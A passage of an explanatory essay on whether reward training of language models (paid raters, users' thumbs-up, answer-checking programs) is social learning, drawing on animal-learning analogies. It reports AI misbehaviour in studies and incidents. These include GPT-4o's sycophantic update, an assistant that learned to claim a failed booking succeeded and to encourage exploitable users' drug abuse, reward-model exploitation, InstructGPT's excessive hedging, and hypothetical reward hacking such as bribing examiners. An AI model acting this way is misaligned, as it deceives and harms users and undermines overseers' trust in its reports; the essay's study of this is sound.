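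So even if the rater, the judgement and the answer were the same, the learning would be asocial if the learner wrote the answer and social if another model did. It seems odd for the classification to depend on who wrote the answer. The cowbird's case is simpler, because the male must sing before a female can respond to his song.

### At most one bit per comparison

A choice between two answers can convey at most one bit, the amount of information in the toss of a fair coin. Fifty thousand comparisons therefore convey at most 50,000 bits, or 6,250 bytes, about the size of a plain text file of a thousand words.

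The amount of information a rater's response can convey depends on the question. Christiano and colleagues also let contractors say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. With four possible responses, each comparison conveys at most two bits. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, but there are only 362,880 possible orders without ties, so the ranking conveys at most about 18.5 bits rather than 36.

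In practice, a comparison conveys less than the maximum of one bit. If the reward model already predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer, learning the rater's choice adds about 0.84 bits on average. Raters also disagree with each other. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' training contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Suppose for simplicity that one answer in each pair better fits a shared standard, and that every contractor independently picks it with the same probability. To agree that often, each must pick it about 84% of the time, so one contractor's choice conveys only about 0.36 bits about the standard. At that rate, 50,000 comparisons would convey about 18,000 bits.

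The reward model can score millions of answers, but its scores can't contain more information about the raters than the raters' choices did. Pretraining data contains far more information. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If each token conveyed only one bit, the text would still contain at least 200 million times as much information as 50,000 comparisons.

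Raters can change a model's behaviour a great deal with few bits of information if pretraining has already given it the ability to produce the answers they want. Similarly, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million, as long as the item is on the list. Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, though the smaller model had learned from answers the contractors wrote as well as from their comparisons.

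InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French, although more than 96% of its training prompts across all three stages of development were in English. The contractors can't have taught it French. They seem to have strengthened a general tendency to do what a prompt asks, and pretraining supplied the language. InstructGPT sometimes replied in English to prompts in other languages.

Comparisons can only select among answers that somebody or something has produced. The formula for the new probabilities multiplies an answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its score, so an answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give almost any string of words some tiny probability, but an answer that never appears in training never receives a score.

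Developers can partly get round this by repeating the cycle. They collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, fit a new reward model and train again, so that raters choose among better answers each time. This looks a lot like shaping. Ouyang and colleagues made limited use of it, since most of their comparisons were of answers from models that had learned only by imitation.

### Experiments that change the raters

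Developers could test the source criterion (whether what is learned depends on what another individual knows or prefers) by training copies of one model on different people's judgements and checking whether the copies turn out differently. Ali and colleagues did something close to this. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person used five-point scales to rate five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results.

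| Raters compared | Difference in their ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated the answers 18% less toxic | Women's ratings produced models that scored 0.035 lower on toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated the answers 27% more emotionally aware | Liberals' ratings produced models that scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
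| White and Black participants | Black participants rated the answers 44% more emotionally aware | White participants' ratings produced models that scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |

All three differences between the models were statistically significant, and each was confined to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness. In each case, the models trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better, presumably because those ratings gave them more to correct. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, however, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The source criterion requires only that the models differed.

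The differences are small, at 3 to 5 percentage points. One reason may be that people in the same group disagreed a lot. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), language models could not reproduce people's ratings of texts from facts such as age and gender alone, but did much better when they learned from examples of each person's ratings. Comparing individual raters with strong and opposite tastes might therefore produce larger differences than comparing men with women.

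The seven kinds of model gave consistent results, so the effect doesn't depend on the choice of model. But they all learned from the same sets of ratings, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a fresh sample of conservatives or liberals would have the same effect. Training models on two random halves of one group would show how much results can differ by chance.

Changing the preferences directly can have much larger effects. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), training on comparisons in which people favoured concise answers made a model's answers 60% shorter. Only about 40% of the preference categories led to a significant improvement, and the paper suggests that such training suits style better than accuracy. This fits the idea that training on comparisons selects among things the model can already do, since a model can write less without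 learning new facts.

None of these experiments tests the whole procedure. A full test would fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model by reinforcement learning, and compare the copies. There is no known experiment of this kind from 2025 or 2026.

Ouyang and colleagues compared reward models across raters by dividing their contractors into five groups and training each model on data from four groups. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors in the group left out 69.6% of the time. A second set of contractors, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first set did.

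These results suggest that one competent contractor could often replace another without much effect, but they don't count against the source criterion. Two handlers who both want a dog to ring a bell are also interchangeable, and the dog still learns what they want. The results do make it harder to say whose preferences the model has learned, because raters may agree for many reasons, including having read the same instructions.

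### Instructions that someone else wrote

Ouyang and colleagues chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a test task, wrote detailed instructions for them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledge that the model therefore learned their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

InstructGPT may have learned one of its faults from an instruction given to its raters. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this excessive caution came partly from telling raters to reward humility about what one knows. If they are right, the raters favoured answers that hedged, the reward model picked up this preference, and the language model learned to hedge.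 The hedging would then be an unintended result of the rewards, like the simulated dog's pacing up and down its path.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public might. Coyne thinks that developers often mix these roles without noticing and that a single procedure should not try to serve all of them.

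Under the source criterion, whose preferences the model learns depends on the raters' role. In the first role, the model learns what the designers want, and the raters are like assistants who hand out biscuits from a list. Coyne regards testing raters against the designers' own answers as a sign of this role, and Ouyang and colleagues' selection test fits that description. In the other two, what the model learns is supposed to depend on the knowledge or preferences of the raters, or of the people they represent. All three count as social learning by the source criterion, because what the model learns always depends on what some other person knows or wants.

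Real raters don't seem to be perfect assistants. Ali and colleagues gave everyone the same definitions of toxicity and emotional awareness, yet groups of raters still differed. But the researchers' decisions mattered more than who the raters were. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, while training only on majority votes reduced it by 0.158. That difference is more than twice the one between models trained on women's and men's ratings.

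Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed worked worst, with a reduction of 0.039. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The small amount of data left may also partly explain the result, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Having less data can't explain everything, though, because averaging the ratings also left only one rating per answer and worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

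Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer rating questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is worded. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so averaging would not cancel it out.

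This weakens the verdict on the source criterion but doesn't reverse it. A model trained on such ratings would still turn out differently with different raters, but it would partly be learning how they tend to fill in forms. Similarly, if a handler tends to press the clicker by accident when a dog barks, the dog will learn to bark. Its learning depends on the handler, but not on anything the handler knows or prefers.

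A better experiment would vary the raters and the instructions separately. If new instructions changed the model and new raters didn't, the raters would be passing on the designers' preferences. If new raters changed the model under the same instructions, the raters would be adding preferences of their own. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how instructions affect the ratings and the model's eventual behaviour.

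The developers clearly meet the teaching criterion, since they intend the model to learn. They pick the prompts, write the instructions and arrange the procedure so that the model will change. The contractors' intentions are less certain. Ali and colleagues told their participants that the ratings would help to train future models, but a person can know this and still only be trying to finish the job. The same judgement could be teaching from one contractor and piecework from another, and the model would learn the same thing from both.

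So it makes more sense to treat the developers and raters together as the teacher, and together they meet the criterion. They would fall under coaching, on the teaching side of Hoppitt and colleagues' table, because their response is meant to encourage some of the model's answers and discourage others. Caro and Hauser's requirement that a teacher gain no immediate benefit would disqualify contractors because they are paid, but it would disqualify schoolteachers for the same reason.

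## Rewards from users' thumbs-up and from answer-checking programs

Developers can get rewards for a language model's answers without paying people to judge them. Chatbot users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and developers can turn those presses into a reward. For some questions, such as sums, a program can check the answer without anyone reading it.

### An update that flattered its users

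On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, and they mostly study cases where a model agrees with a user's mistake.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

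Giving more weight to the reward from users' thumbs-up can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. In an invented example, the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs-up reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up reward has a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.66. If it has half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

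OpenAI says that users' feedback "likely" amplified the shift, since it can favour agreeable answers. It doesn't report training the same model without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed.

The tests before the launch mostly looked good, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Such trials measure things like thumbs-up rates and how much people use the model, so they were unlikely to expose a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up by flattery.

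By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

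### Users and cowbirds

People who press thumbs-up probably do so just because they like the answer. They resemble female cowbirds, whose wing strokes shape what males sing. Under Hoppitt and colleagues' scheme, both would count as inadvertent coaches.

Some users think they influence the model. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions, describes people who thought that users had collectively made ChatGPT sycophantic, though many others called it a business decision to keep people engaged. A user who presses the thumbs-up button to improve the model comes closer to teaching. OpenAI meant the model to learn from the presses, but it didn't want the model to become sycophantic.

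A male cowbird sings to win a female, so a song that pleases her is a good song, but an answer about a medicine can please the person who asked and still be wrong. That person probably asked because she didn't know the answer, so her thumbs-up is weak evidence that it is right. Her thumbs-down may be better evidence that it is wrong, particularly if she has followed the advice and it failed. OpenAI says thumbs data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

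### Learning what people like to hear

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. It depends on whether answers that agree with a user's mistake tend to score higher than answers that correct it. A simplified version of their result follows from the formula for the probabilities of answers after training with paid raters. If all agreeing answers score g points more than all correcting ones, then

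new chance of agreeing = p × e^(g/β) / (p × e^(g/β) + 1 − p)

where p is the old chance of agreeing and β is the size of the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour.

| Old chance of agreeing with a mistake | Extra score for agreeing | β | New chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 41% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| 30% | −0.5 | 1 | 21% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6% |

The third row shows why *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, warns against saying that training on human preferences always increases sycophancy. The last row shows that a model that hardly ever gives in to users is fairly safe even from a biased reward.

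To measure the bias, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that went along with the user scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers to these questions, agreement with the user rose as the number of candidates grew, while on the other questions it fell.

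The reward models favoured correction more often than agreement, which doesn't fit the idea that people's approval teaches only flattery. These were not OpenAI's reward models, though, and the researchers had told a model to agree or disagree, so its answers may differ from those it would give unprompted. Even so, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that people might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels more supportive or because the judge shares the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, they expect more sycophancy when people judge answers to their own questions. Users who press thumbs-up always do this, while developers can give paid raters other people's questions. Users' approval would then be the riskier reward, but the paper doesn't test this conjecture.

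The preference is well documented. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people and reward models sometimes prefer convincing answers that confirm a user's mistaken belief. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises measurements from 2025 in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time and supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they heard. These studies looked at finished models, which had learned from several rewards, so they can't show which reward was responsible. But the facts of a conflict don't depend on who describes it, so a model that supports each side in turn must be responding to who is asking.

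Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an AI assistant only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The reward depended on what the user believed about the ticket, and a false claim was the easiest way to influence that belief.

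In another task, simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug abuse. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Williams and colleagues designed the users to be exploitable and concede that some of the set-ups are unrealistic, so the experiments show what could happen but don't measure how often it does.

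They also make it harder to separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of what pleases people. A model that can identify which users want encouragement has learned something true about those users, but they were asking about something else.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the answer key

The Chinese company DeepSeek took people's approval out of the reward almost entirely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how its researchers trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The reward has two parts with equal weight:

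reward = accuracy + format

For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earns a format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, but no part of the reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made an answer more or less likely according to how it compared with the other 15:

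advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every answer has the right format. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. R1-Zero could therefore improve only on questions that it already sometimes answered correctly.

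Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, far more than a team of contractors could read. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers combined several attempts at each problem. Its answers grew longer, and it started to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it began to use "wait" much more often while reconsidering a step. The researchers had not given it worked examples at this stage or rewarded it for checking its work.

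DeepSeek's researchers conclude that the key is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. But people had supplied a good deal before the first reward. The underlying model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code, and could already solve about one competition problem in six. Some of that text came from web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. People also chose the questions, wrote the instruction to reason before answering, and limited the length of answers. When they doubled that limit late in training, the length and accuracy of the answers both jumped.

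R1-Zero was worse at things the program didn't check. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which rates models by how often a judge prefers their answers. DeepSeek's next model, R1, scored 87.6 after further training with examples and reward models. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made it slightly less accurate but easier for people to read. An earlier DeepSeek model provided the preferences for R1's helpfulness reward by judging 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because R1 could learn to exploit the reward model over more steps.

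### Sums and scorpions

The accuracy reward resembles what Hoppitt and colleagues call opportunity providing. DeepSeek's researchers chose the problems, much as adult meerkats choose which scorpions to give a pup, but the researchers couldn't choose the solutions. Another company using those problems would have had the same right answers.

A meerkat pup that subdues a scorpion gets to eat it, but a language model gets no reward for a correct sum unless people write a program that provides one. In this respect, R1-Zero is more like a dog whose handler has built a machine that drops a biscuit whenever the dog picks the right bin.

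The program also depends on an answer key, and if the key is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer, whereas a scorpion can't be wrong in this way. The rewards for format and for keeping to one language are coaching even by a strict reading, since they exist only because the researchers wanted those behaviors.

### Rewards grounded in consequences

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) distinguishes rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert judges an action before its consequences are known, from grounded rewards, which measure those consequences. An expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward.

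Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits what a model can learn, because the model can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Their evidence includes AlphaProof, a program that started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also quote DeepSeek's paper on R1-Zero, a model that supports their argument fairly well because it could earn rewards without a rater first recognising its way of reasoning as good.

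Their examples don't line up with the source criterion.

| Reward | Grounded, by Silver and Sutton's account | Depends on someone's knowledge or preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide levels, for an agent working on global warming | Yes | No |
| Resting heart rate, for a health assistant | Yes | No |
| A student's exam results, for a language tutor | Yes | Partly, on what examiners accept |
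| A report that a cake was tasty | Yes | Yes, on the eater's tastes |
| Likes | Yes | Yes, on the tastes of those who click |
| An expert's verdict on an untried recipe | No | Yes, on the expert's knowledge and tastes |

Silver and Sutton don't claim that grounded rewards exclude people, and they note in a footnote that a dog "learns entirely from experience, but human interaction is part of its experience". By that standard, a dog trained with biscuits learns from experience, even though its handler, like the expert they describe, watches an action and decides whether it is good.

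Likes are the most awkward entry in the table because a like is much the same as a thumbs-up. The GPT-4o update seems to show that such a reward can be grounded and still train a model to flatter users. Silver and Sutton could reply that users mostly press the button right after reading, before acting on the advice, so a thumbs-up is a prejudgement by a non-expert. That seems right, and OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight is a step towards grounding. But whether a like counts as grounded then depends on when the person clicks and what has happened by then, which Silver and Sutton's list leaves out.

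They also propose that users' satisfaction should adjust how a system combines its measurements, so that people can correct a badly chosen reward. User feedback was one of the reasons OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. The first users to try the model had liked it, though, so their satisfaction was misleading at first.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the proposal fails for powerful systems. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a system can raise a measurement without achieving what the measurement stands for. A system rewarded for the steps on a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. A system could also force people to report that they are satisfied, so using satisfaction to choose among the measurements doesn't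 help if all of them can be abused. Byrnes is writing about future systems that plan far better than GPT-4o did, but the assistant that lied about bookings had already learned to improve its ratings without booking anything.

*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to Silver and Sutton on a personal blog, accepts that systems need signals from what actually happened but objects that they leave out learning from others through language. R1-Zero also illustrates this objection. It learned by trial and error to use mathematics it had got from what people had written.

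### Users, raters and programs in order

The source criterion puts checking programs at the asocial end. If different people had run DeepSeek's training, R1-Zero might have practised on other problems and in another format, but it would still have had to give correct answers. Code is a less certain case than arithmetic, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the test writer forgot. A model that exploits this gap has learned something that depends on that person's omission.

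Users and paid raters are harder to rank by their distance from the answer-checking programs. What a model learns depends on people's judgements in both cases, so both meet the criterion. A paid rater's judgement depends on the designers' preferences as well as the rater's own, so it is no less dependent on people than the judgement of a user, who follows no instructions and often can't tell whether an answer is true.

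The difference may be in what people pass on. A rater who checks an answer against a textbook passes on knowledge. So does a rater with a mistaken belief, in the sense that the model learns what the rater thinks is true. A user who likes being told she is right passes on a preference. The criterion treats knowledge and preferences alike, so it can't rank one above the other.

Some users would also change places with raters in the ordering. A programmer who runs the model's code, sees it crash and presses thumbs-down is reporting much the same thing as a checking program, whereas a paid rater who thinks the same code looks elegant has only read it. It would therefore make more sense to order individual judgements, rather than groups of people, by how much the judge has seen of what the answer led to. Developers who pool all the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into one reward lose that information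 unless they also record what users did before they clicked.
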